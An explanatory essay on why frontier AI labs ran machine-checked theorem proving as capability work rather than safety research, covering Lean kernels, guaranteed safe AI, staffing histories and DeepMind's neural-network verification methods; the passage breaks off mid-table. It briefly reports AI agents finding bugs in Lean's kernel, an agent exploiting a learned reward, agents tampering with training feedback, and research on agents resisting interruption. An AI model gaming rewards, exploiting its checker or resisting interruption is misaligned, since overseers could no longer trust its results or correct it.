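# Why frontier AI labs ran theorem proving as capability research and not as safety research

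## Machine-checked proof, and three explanations for where the work sat

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof written as code. Examples include Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Rocq, formerly called Coq. During the 2020s, several frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) built AI systems that find proofs these programs accept. OpenAI and Meta each built one for school olympiad problems in 2022. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and in November 2026 a mathematician published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

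Teams devoted to reasoning, reinforcement learning or science ran most of these projects. Some safety researchers saw machine-checked proof as a route to AI that people could trust, and labs could in principle have run the same projects as safety work, but they mostly did not. Whether this separation was as real as it looks, and why it arose, depends partly on what a checked proof establishes.

### What the machine checks

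A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Here is a very small one, adapted from the official tutorial, Lean's *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and an assumption labelled h that both hold (the symbol ∧ means "and"). The conclusion, that q and p both hold, comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof. `And.right h` extracts a proof of q from the assumption, `And.left h` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` joins the two, in that order, into a proof of "q and p".

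Lean treats each proposition as a type, which in programming means a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. The members of the type p are the proofs of p, so Lean checks a proof by type checking, just as a compiler checks that a function that takes a number isn't given text. In the example, Lean works out that the second line has the type "q and p", which matches the statement. If the two pieces were in the other order, the type would be "p and q", and Lean would reject the proof.

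Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Users seldom write long proofs in this form. They issue commands called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with ideally simpler ones, until none remain. According to Rocq's manual, the tactics build a proof term, which a separate component called the kernel then verifies. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of an AI prover, in which a neural network suggests the next tactic and a search algorithm explores the resulting tree of goals.

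The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Search, editing tools and convenient notation are outside it. Computer scientists call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, and it means nobody has to trust whatever found the proof. If a language model proposes a thousand bad proofs and one good one, a sound kernel accepts only the good one.

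The kernel is useful to both capability and safety researchers. It can supply a verifiable reward for training a model, which is a training signal that an automatic check computes with no human or model judging the answer. AlphaProof learned from such a reward. The kernel also gives people who are worried about AI systems a way to rely on a system's output without having to trust the system itself.

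Kernels are software, though, and can have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in Lean's own kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof several times with independently written code. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, so users must still trust both the official kernel and that assumption. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how mathematicians turned to con-leche when the Riemann proof appeared. He also says he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to.

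A sound kernel does not guarantee that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. This mistake is harmless because no proof of a false statement will pass. A true statement that is weaker than the reader supposes is more troublesome, because its proof will pass. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never said that it did). Reading the statement can also take serious work. The company Axiom's formal version of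 the classification of finite simple groups rests on around 5,600 lines of definitions.

For these reasons, people who work on verification speak of a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a proof to be relied on. *The Lean Language Reference*, the official manual, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code, and names "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for its strictest procedure. In that procedure, a person writes the statement in a trusted environment, and a tool builds the proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual lists human error in the statement among the remaining risks.

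Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) traces the term to mathematics but also describes possible uses in software verification and legal reasoning. In an early experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, a language model correctly translated about 30% of competition-level statements into formal language, and over 70% from formal language into English. Current models do far better. A mistranslated theorem may not matter much to a lab that wants training problems, since a model can still practise on it. But if a safety requirement is mistranslated, the machine proves that the wrong requirement is met.

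### Mathematics, software and neural networks

The term "formal proof" covers three activities. Proving a mathematical theorem is the simplest to set up, because the objects are exact by definition and the proof doesn't depend on anything outside mathematics.

Proving a property of software begins with a specification, an exact statement of the property the program should have. For a compression program, it might be that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. According to Lean's tutorial, there is in practice no sharp line between this and mathematics, because once a program is described in mathematical terms, a claim about its correctness is a theorem. Such proofs were long rare because they took so much work. Yang and colleagues note that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), took more than 20 person-years. AI systems'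 skills do seem to carry over to software verification. In a talk on Lean, De Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) explains that any formal verification needs a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier then checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. Neural networks cause problems with all three. The system is a mass of numbers adjusted by training, and its structure does not reveal why it works. The environment may be a city street at rush hour, where engineers may be unable even to list the relevant variables. And nobody knows how to write Φ for a component that has to tell humans from other objects.

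Some properties of networks are exact enough to prove. One such property is that a classifier f assigns the same label to an image x after any change r no larger than some bound ε, so f(x + r) = f(x) for every r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε. Proving this doesn't show that the original label was right. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole machine rather than the learned component, for instance that a moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object. This makes the property Φ easy to write, but the system S and its environment E remain as hard to model as before.

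A system that excels at olympiad problems has an obvious use in verifying software and a much less obvious one in verifying another neural network. Both are called "formal verification", and some people disagree about whether theorem proving is safety research because they have different kinds in mind.

### Capability research, safety research and guaranteed safe AI

The stated aim of capability research is to make AI able to do more, and that of safety research is to prevent harm from AI systems, including harm from systems pursuing goals nobody intended. Defining the two by aim is practical because outsiders can read a project's stated aim, while its effects may take decades to become clear. The drawback is that a project's label may not match how its results are used. A prover built to win medals can later be used to verify a cryptographic library, and building a prover for software verification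 can make a model better at reasoning.

*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes a capability aim when it says that the field includes building stronger AI systems, with mathematics as a testbed for general reasoning. Yang and colleagues want AI to master mathematics, and also expect the same advances to make ordinary software and hardware much more robust. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, concede that no clear boundary separates safety from capabilities research. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. It began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful.

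The most ambitious proposal for using proof in safety is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. These parts resemble the S, E and Φ of ordinary verification, with E enlarged to cover every future effect that bears on safety. A better theorem prover would help the verifier most directly, and researchers dispute how much it would help with the world model and the specification.

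### The three explanations and what each predicts

One possible explanation is strategy. People with authority over research may have considered whether machine-checked proof would make advanced AI safer, and concluded that it would not, or not soon enough. If so, research agendas, interviews or staff recollections should show that people with a say in the decision held this view around the time the lab decided where to place the work. A sceptical essay by a safety researcher at another organization would show that the opinion was in circulation, but not that it determined the lab's decision.

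Incentives could also explain the pattern, even if the labs never judged whether theorem proving helps safety. Theorem proving offered them a clean training signal, prestige and perhaps revenue, and the work may have followed those rewards. If so, effort should rise when the rewards rise, and projects should favour targets that impress outsiders or improve a product. Some evidence comes from Delaney and colleagues, who collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They placed two of the papers under "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs of how a system will behave. They judged the corporate incentives for such work to be weak because it attracts little public attention, regulators cannot easily require it, and it is unlikely to make near-term products more useful.

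The category behind that count also includes theoretical work on the nature of agency and proposals to emulate the human brain, so the count does not measure proof research specifically. The search for papers outside the companies' own websites relied on safety-related terms in the title, so it would have missed theorem-proving papers whose titles lacked them. The survey does suggest a more specific version of the prediction. If incentives explain the pattern, labs should have funded provers, which improve their models, and neglected world models and safety specifications, which do not.

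One explanation is that the work ended up in capability research by accident. For example, someone with a background in game-playing AI might start a proof project in the group where they already work, and the project stays there because a merger later dissolves a team that might have adopted it. If so, placement should have depended on individual careers and reorganizations. Labs under similar commercial pressures should have put the work in different places, and a project should have moved or ended when its founder left.

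The explanations based on strategy, incentives and accident all assume a clear separation between theorem proving and safety research. There may have been less separation to explain, for either of two reasons. First, it may have been partial, with people and ideas crossing it regularly. Christian Szegedy, then at Elon Musk's company x.AI, co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which lists a 2020 paper of his on autoformalization among the central examples of its approach. If such cases were common, author lists should overlap and papers on theorem proving should mention safety. Second, tools for proving theorems about exactly defined objects may have had little to offer a safety team studying a large neural network. In that case, safety researchers who tried formal methods should have built different tools and run into the problems of specification and scale, and interest in provers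 should have grown once the object of study became software.

Mismatch resembles strategy but does not require anyone to have made a decision. The explanations can also combine. A manager might turn down a verification project both because the methods do not scale and because no customer would pay for it, but write down only the technical reason. The main way to tell the explanations apart is to check which factor changed just before the work moved, grew or stopped.

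Author lists, job advertisements, team pages, papers, announcements and interviews are public, but planning documents, budgets, rejected proposals and arguments over headcount mostly are not. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may also hold back safety research itself, for example because it would help competitors build more capable systems. Careers and rewards routinely leave public traces, while a decision not to pursue something usually leaves none. The strategy account is therefore harder to support from public evidence, whether or not it is true, and failing to find the judgments it predicts is only weak evidence against it.

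## Staffing records: who ran the theorem-proving projects

Papers name the researchers who wrote them, and labs usually credit other staff in the acknowledgements. Together with published career histories, these lists show where the main theorem-proving projects came from, who worked on more than one of them, and where people went afterwards. They do not show why a manager put a project in one department rather than another.

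The table covers eight projects in order of publication.

| Project | Leading figures and their earlier field | Where it sat | What became of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOList (2019) | Christian Szegedy, image recognition | Google Research | Szegedy left for x.AI in 2023 |
| GPT-f (2020) and an olympiad prover (2022) | Stanislas Polu, software engineering; Ilya Sutskever, deep learning | OpenAI research | Polu left to start a company; other people did the later mathematics work |
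| HyperTree Proof Search (2022) | Guillaume Lample, machine translation | Meta's AI research lab | Most of the authors built the LLaMA language model |
| AlphaGeometry (January 2024) | Trieu Trinh and Thang Luong, language models | Google Brain, then Google DeepMind | Luong's side moved towards proofs in ordinary language |
| AlphaProof (begun 2022, announced July 2024) | Thomas Hubert, game-playing AI; Rishi Mehta; Laurent Sartran, language models | Google DeepMind, announced under "Science" | Several members worked on AlphaProof Nexus |
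| AlphaProof Nexus (May 2026) | Swarat Chaudhuri, program synthesis; Pushmeet Kohli, computer vision and verification | Google DeepMind | Collaborations with mathematicians continued |
| Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | Tianyi Peng, operations research | A small team at Anthropic | The platform it used is open to anyone |
| 722 manuscripts (October 2026) | Sébastien Bubeck, OpenAI's head of mathematics research, machine-learning theory | Evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model | Too recent to tell |

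The third column lists no safety teams. The evidence is good for the first six projects, whose authors and affiliations are well documented. It is weaker for the last two because their public descriptions don't specify which department ran them.

### Google, OpenAI and Meta before 2023

HOList let researchers train neural networks to choose proof steps in an older proof assistant called HOL Light. Kshitij Bansal, Sarah Loos, Markus Rabe, Szegedy and Stewart Wilcox published it in 2019. Szegedy was already known for his work on image recognition, and in 2013 was first author of the paper that made adversarial examples widely known. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a neural network to mislabel them. Loos and Rabe had both trained in formal verification, and Loos's doctoral research included proofs that cars under a particular form of automatic cruise control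 would not collide. So Google had people in this group who knew how to prove that a machine is safe, and had them work on mathematics. We can't determine from the author list whether any of them proposed something else.

At OpenAI, Polu and Sutskever built GPT-f, a language model that proposed proof steps in a system called Metamath. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit it with the first machine-generated proofs contributed to a formal library. Polu was an engineer who had previously worked at the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. Jesse Michael Han, a mathematician who had helped verify a famous result in set theory using Lean, joined them for the work on school olympiad problems, which the three announced in 2022. Polu then left to co-found Dust, a company that builds AI assistants for businesses. Han also founded a start-up, and by 2025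 he was working outside the frontier labs at Math, Inc., which develops autoformalization tools, with Szegedy, who had come from another of the early projects.

Meta's HyperTree Proof Search had eight authors, most of them at the company's AI research lab in Paris. Its search method borrowed from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go through self-play. Guillaume Lample, the first author, had worked on machine translation and on training neural networks to solve integrals. Six of the eight also co-wrote the paper on LLaMA, the language model that Meta released in February 2023, less than a year after the prover. Lample and Timothée Lacroix left that spring to co-found the French company Mistral. Amaury Hayat, a mathematician who did not work on LLaMA, later built another prover with a smaller group that included Meta researchers.

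At Google, OpenAI and Meta, the work shrank or changed hands when its leaders left, as one would expect if individual careers determined where each lab placed it. But if careers alone had determined this, similar labs should have placed the work differently, and all three ran it as general machine-learning research. Meta is weak evidence on this point because in 2022 it had no alignment team comparable with those at OpenAI and DeepMind and so, unlike OpenAI, had no obvious safety group that could have taken the project.

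The LLaMA overlap fits the incentives explanation rather well, since a group that knew how to train large neural networks on mathematics moved to the product that Meta and its competitors suddenly wanted most. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that the researchers found language models more interesting, and we can't distinguish the two from bylines alone.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of work

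Google DeepMind's olympiad result of July 2024 combined two systems with different origins. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) credits Hubert, Mehta and Sartran with leading the development of AlphaProof, one of the two, and David Silver and Pushmeet Kohli with advising it. Silver had led AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Hubert was one of the main authors of AlphaZero. Two of AlphaProof's sixteen key contributors, Aja Huang and Julian Schrittwieser, had also worked on those programs. AlphaProof coupled a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, so this group was applying its own method to theorem proving.

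AlphaGeometry came from the language-model researchers at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023. Trinh developed it while a doctoral student at New York University, with co-authors including Luong and Quoc Le. A language model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a separate program, not Lean, derives the consequences by fixed rules. Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi led the second version, which solved the olympiad's geometry problem while AlphaProof solved two in algebra and one in number theory.

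Silver, Le, Kohli and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, coordinated and managed the whole effort. Hassabis's involvement matters for the strategy explanation because the person with the most authority over research at the lab knew the project well and helped run it, so senior leaders probably did not overlook its placement outside the safety teams. The credits don't show whether Hassabis or anyone else ever considered putting it in a safety team.

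Google DeepMind filed the announcement under "Science" on its website, which also has a category for responsibility and safety, but a blog post's category is only slight evidence of how the lab was organized. A year later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced the next olympiad result under "Research". Edward Lockhart had been a key contributor to AlphaProof. The 2025 system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, an approach the lab had already tried alongside AlphaProof in 2024, and Luong led that work in both years. The formal and ordinary-language work had begun to merge, and the competition result no longer depended on a proof assistant.

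Two accounts of the same project can also credit people differently. In 2024 Google DeepMind listed Amol Mandhane among AlphaProof's "past contributors", and Goran Žužić and Fabian Pedregosa among the people who built its informal components, such as the part that guesses a final answer before the prover tries to prove it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the full technical account published in *Nature*, lists all three as authors. Anyone counting overlaps between teams would get slightly different numbers from the two lists.

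The same caution applies to AlphaProof's successor, though its overlap in staff is large enough to be informative. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which general language models write Lean proofs and can use AlphaProof to fill the harder gaps. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five of the paper's 20 authors, Hubert, Huang, Eric Wieser, Lei Yu and Miklós Horváth, had been leaders or key contributors on AlphaProof in 2024. Kohli, who had advised AlphaProof, was one of the new paper's two contacts. The other was Chaudhuri, an academic specialist in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification.

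Many of the remaining authors came from the AlphaEvolve team at Google DeepMind. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by having a language model propose variations and keeping the best. Silver, who left the company around the beginning of 2026 to found his own, is not an author, and neither are Mehta and Sartran. The work had moved mainly from the people who train game-playing systems to a group under Kohli that applies AI to scientific problems, but it remained on the capability and science side throughout.

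One result from Tsoukalas and colleagues suggests why a specialist team became less necessary. After the full system solved its nine Erdős problems, they tried a much simpler version, in which a general Gemini model wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. It also solved all nine, but cost more on the harder ones. The lab still needed experts, but partly for a different job, checking that each formal statement captured the original conjecture. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that the paper's one university-based author was the mathematician Gergely Bérczi.

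### Small teams with general models

OpenAI had already gone further in this direction. Its 2025 olympiad team consisted of Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, who was known for programs that beat professionals at poker. According to Scientific American, the team used a general-purpose reasoning model. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a two-month final sprint in which the team built on infrastructure from the rest of the company and deliberately favored techniques that would work outside mathematics. Their model wrote its proofs for human readers. None of the three had signed OpenAI's 2022 announcement, so the project had new staff, although it targeted the same competition.

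In 2026, OpenAI returned to Lean to certify what a general model had already found. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its forthcoming Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each. Sébastien Bubeck is the company's head of mathematics research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. He came from Microsoft and had worked on machine learning theory before studying what large language models can do.

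The October release was much larger and needed even less human effort per result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems while evaluating it, and published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, with about three hours of computing per result at the rate of ChatGPT Pro. In one exception, a person edited the write-up of a result about the Riemann zeta function to make it readable.

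In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. They report that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof and that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved. Soon after the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Since most of the results had no complete formal proof, Lean was one check among several.

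The release looks like a model evaluation that happened to produce a lot of mathematics, so Bubeck's title does not establish that a mathematics group ran it. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked labs to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for ten of the proofs. Outsiders therefore know little about who chose the problems or how the work was organized.

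Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem began with the interests of one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and also has a research group at Columbia University's business school. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and a group at Imperial College London had been translating a version of the argument into Lean since 2024, with funding until 2029. Anthropic says that Peng set out to see whether Claude could make any progress on the problem, and that the first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well.

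They succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had developed with academic colleagues. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, names the builders as Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, some of whom are its members. Yuen and Marwaha came from quantum computing. Chen and colleagues explain that the platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent facing a hard theorem can write a proof that assumes several easier statements, which other agents then try to prove. In an ordinary Prove2Me project, people check the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones before the agents start, and Lean checks the intermediate steps.

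The Fermat run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* attributes it to "a small team". The team members sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. AI agents produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, using a general-purpose research model and about six billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write.

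Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it relies on, so after the run the team recompiled everything and built it as a single Lean project. They also checked it with an independently written kernel, which accepted every declaration. The result is correct but hard to reuse. Asked to assess it, Claude noted that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file, and that the major theorems appear only in the restricted forms the argument needed.

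In 2022, a safety team that wanted a strong prover would have needed reinforcement-learning specialists and a lot of computing power for training. By 2026, a small team with access to a general model and an academic group's platform could produce the largest Lean proof yet constructed. The need for specialists and computing power could help explain why safety teams left provers to others at the beginning of the decade, but it explains much less about 2026.

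### Researchers who moved between safety and theorem proving

Geoffrey Irving made the earliest prominent move from theorem proving to safety research. In 2016 Irving, then at Google, co-wrote DeepMath with Szegedy and others, which trained a neural network to pick out known theorems likely to help prove a new one. He joined OpenAI's safety team the following year, and in 2018 he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should debate a question in front of a human judge. The proposal drew on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier can check the claims of a much stronger prover by questioning it. It brought an idea related to formal proof into safety research, but it didn't need a proof assistant. Irving later led alignment research at DeepMind and became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

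Borja Ibarz moved the other way, from safety research to theorem proving. In 2018 Ibarz was first author of a paper, with Irving and Amodei among the co-authors, on training agents to play Atari games from people's demonstrations and their judgments about which of two clips showed better play. The work was part of a collaboration between the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and one finding was that an agent could exploit mistakes in the reward it had learned from people. By 2024 Ibarz was one of the key contributors to AlphaProof, a system trained with a reward that came from Lean. The credits support only the reading that someone with reinforcement-learning experience moved to another reinforcement-learning project, not that Ibarz was looking for a reward that could not be fooled.

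Laurent Orseau also worked on both AI safety and theorem proving. In 2016 he and Stuart Armstrong published a method for designing agents that do not learn to prevent people from interrupting them. In 2021 he and Eser Aygün were co-authors of a DeepMind paper on training theorem provers. Google DeepMind lists Aygün among AlphaProof's past contributors. Another AlphaProof contributor, Edward Hughes, had co-written a research agenda on building AI systems that cooperate. Alex Wei, a member of OpenAI's 2025 olympiad team, was the first author of a well-known 2023 study of why safety training fails to stop people from tricking chatbots into giving harmful answers.

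Ramana Kumar may have been the person best placed to bring theorem provers into safety research. Before joining DeepMind's safety team, Kumar had helped build CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly, and had worked on a prover that learns which tactics to use. At DeepMind, Kumar co-wrote papers on agents that tamper with the feedback used to train them, and on agents that learn a different goal from the intended one. Kumar is not among the people Google DeepMind credited for AlphaProof in July 2024, although the credits would not show informal advice. The safety team had this expertise but published on other problems. This could be because proof tools had little to offer for the problems the team cared about, or because managers had steered it elsewhere.

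Sutskever's case comes closer to being evidence of a decision. Three years after GPT-f, he became joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then test it heavily. Sutskever knew machine-checked proof at first hand and had the authority to set a safety agenda, but he did not make it the centre of that agenda. This gives some support to the strategy explanation, though it happened after the olympiad project had ended, so it cannot explain where OpenAI had put the work in 2020.

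These careers show that individuals could cross the boundary easily. The moves do not amount to a shared programme, since most of those who moved took up the new team's problems and dropped their old ones. These are also the conspicuous cases, and nobody has published a count of moves between other pairs of teams at the same labs, so it is hard to judge whether such moves were unusually rare or common. Pushmeet Kohli has the most relevant career of the senior people credited on AlphaProof. He had previously led a DeepMind team that worked on verifying neural networks.

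## A case history: DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team

Pushmeet Kohli moved from Microsoft Research to DeepMind in 2017 and first worked there on making machine-learning systems safe to deploy. By 2019 he was leading two groups, one that tested and verified neural networks and another that applied AI to scientific problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The notice for his May 2019 talk in London, *Towards robust and explainable artificial intelligence*, lists both posts.

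DeepMind's verification group, which went by several names including the Robust and Verified AI team, is a case in which a frontier lab did treat formal verification as safety work. Its leader, Kohli, knew the field. He had become interested in formal methods through a course on automata theory as an undergraduate in India, and then interned in Microsoft's formal methods group near Seattle. He turned to computer vision only for his doctorate.

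### Safety as part of building AI

*Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is a long interview with Kohli about both jobs. He described his verification group and DeepMind's technical AGI safety team as sister teams that shared techniques. His group worked on problems in existing systems and the AGI team worked on problems it expected in much more powerful ones, but he thought the underlying questions were much the same.

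Kohli said that many people see safety work as a tax on the real work of making AI more capable. He disagreed, and compared safety work to wearing a seat belt, which hardly affects your chance of arriving on a one-kilometre drive but matters a great deal on a drive around the world. Wiblin compared it to bridge building, where nobody separates the people who build the bridge from the people who stop it falling down, and Kohli agreed. Kohli also agreed that work on capabilities generally makes systems safer along the way.

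A manager who thinks reliability is inseparable from building AI has little reason to insist that a theorem-proving project belongs in a safety team rather than a science team. Kohli does not discuss theorem provers in the interview, but his general outlook suggests that at least one senior person at DeepMind would not have seen the placement of such a project as a choice between safety and something else.

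Kohli was more worried about specifications than about proofs. When Wiblin asked whether anyone could formally verify the systems people want to use, Kohli replied that "you can only verify what you can specify". He thought proving things about networks was very hard, but he saw no fundamental obstacle. Software engineers, he pointed out, had built good tools for showing that programs terminate, even though no method can settle the question for every program. He found it less clear how to specify a task like recognizing a car. People explain it to each other using concepts they share, and a network may not have those concepts.

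### Testing, training and proving

In March 2019 the team described its methods in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham et al., 2019), a post on DeepMind's website. The post defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. It lists seven team members: Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang.

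Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. In the post's example, changing each pixel of a picture by at most 0.0078 switches a classifier from more than 99% confidence that it shows a sloth to more than 99% confidence that it shows a racing car. The team also tested agents in simulated worlds this way. It trained a model to predict which situations would make an agent fail and tried those first, which found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find. On average, one agent navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did, but it never reached the goal in some very simple mazes.

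A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a picture of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, with ten restarts of 200 steps each, failed to make a small network misread the picture. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network read it as a two.

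The team therefore also worked on specification-consistent training, which penalizes a network during training for the worst violation its inputs could cause. Formal verification goes further and proves that a trained network has no violations within some range of inputs. The team treated verification as an optimization problem in which the goal is to find the largest violation. A technique called duality gives an upper limit on that violation without finding it exactly, and if that limit is acceptable, the property holds. The team conceded in its post that such methods "do not easily scale to modern deep learning systems".

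### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, the team's simplest technique, replaces each number in a network with a range guaranteed to contain it. It worked for training as well as verification.

An ordinary layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. It then usually applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2·x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]. The sum is smallest when x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.6, which gives 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. It is largest when x₁ is 1.1 and x₂ is 0.4, which gives 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output lies in [1.2, 1.8]. This proves that the output exceeds 1 for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs, without testing any of them individually.

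For a whole layer, it is quicker to store each range as a midpoint μ and a radius r. If W is the layer's table of weights and b the constants it adds, the new values are:

```
new midpoint = W·μ + b
new radius   = |W|·r
```

Here |W| is the table W with every minus sign removed. In the example, the midpoints 1.0 and 0.5 give 2 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the radii of 0.1 give 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the range is again [1.2, 1.8].

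To verify an image classifier, the program starts with a small range around each pixel's value and repeats this calculation layer by layer. At the end it has a range for each label's score. If the bottom of the correct label's range is above the top of every other label's range, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer.

The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, but it is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a true one. Suppose two units both compute x₁ + x₂, with the same inputs as before, so their difference is always 0. Interval bound propagation records only that each unit lies in [1.3, 1.7], not that both depend on the same inputs. It therefore allows for one being 1.3 while the other is 1.7, and bounds the difference only within [−0.4, 0.4]. If the specification required that the two never differ by more than 0.1, the property would be true,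 but the method could not prove it.

This slack accumulates in a deep network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds in parts of three small networks that recognize digits. The final bounds hardly changed in the two-layer network, because it needed no interval bounds. They moved by about 4 to 6 in the four-layer network. In the six-layer network they moved by 750 or more, which made them useless.

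Tighter methods avoid some of this slack by keeping formulas instead of ranges. If the program stores both units as x₁ + x₂, it can subtract one formula from the other and get 0. ReLU complicates this because its graph has a bend, which these methods enclose between straight lines, again adding some slack. When the bounds are still too loose, a program can split the problem into cases, such as a unit's input being positive or negative, and bound each separately, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

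Gowal and colleagues left the bounds simple and changed the network instead. They trained it to minimize the following quantity:

```
κ · (error on the actual image) + (1 − κ) · (error in the worst case the bounds allow)
```

The researchers began training with κ = 1 and allowed no changes to the image, so that the network first learned to classify. They then gradually lowered κ to ½ and allowed larger changes. The networks adapted, and the bounds became fairly tight. On the smallest network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a leading rival method.

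### What the team could verify

Researchers in this field report a verified error rate, which is the share of test images that a network either gets wrong or cannot be proved to get right under every permitted change to the image. The table gives the results Gowal and colleagues highlighted. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Largest change to a pixel | Previous best verified error | The team's verified error |
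|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
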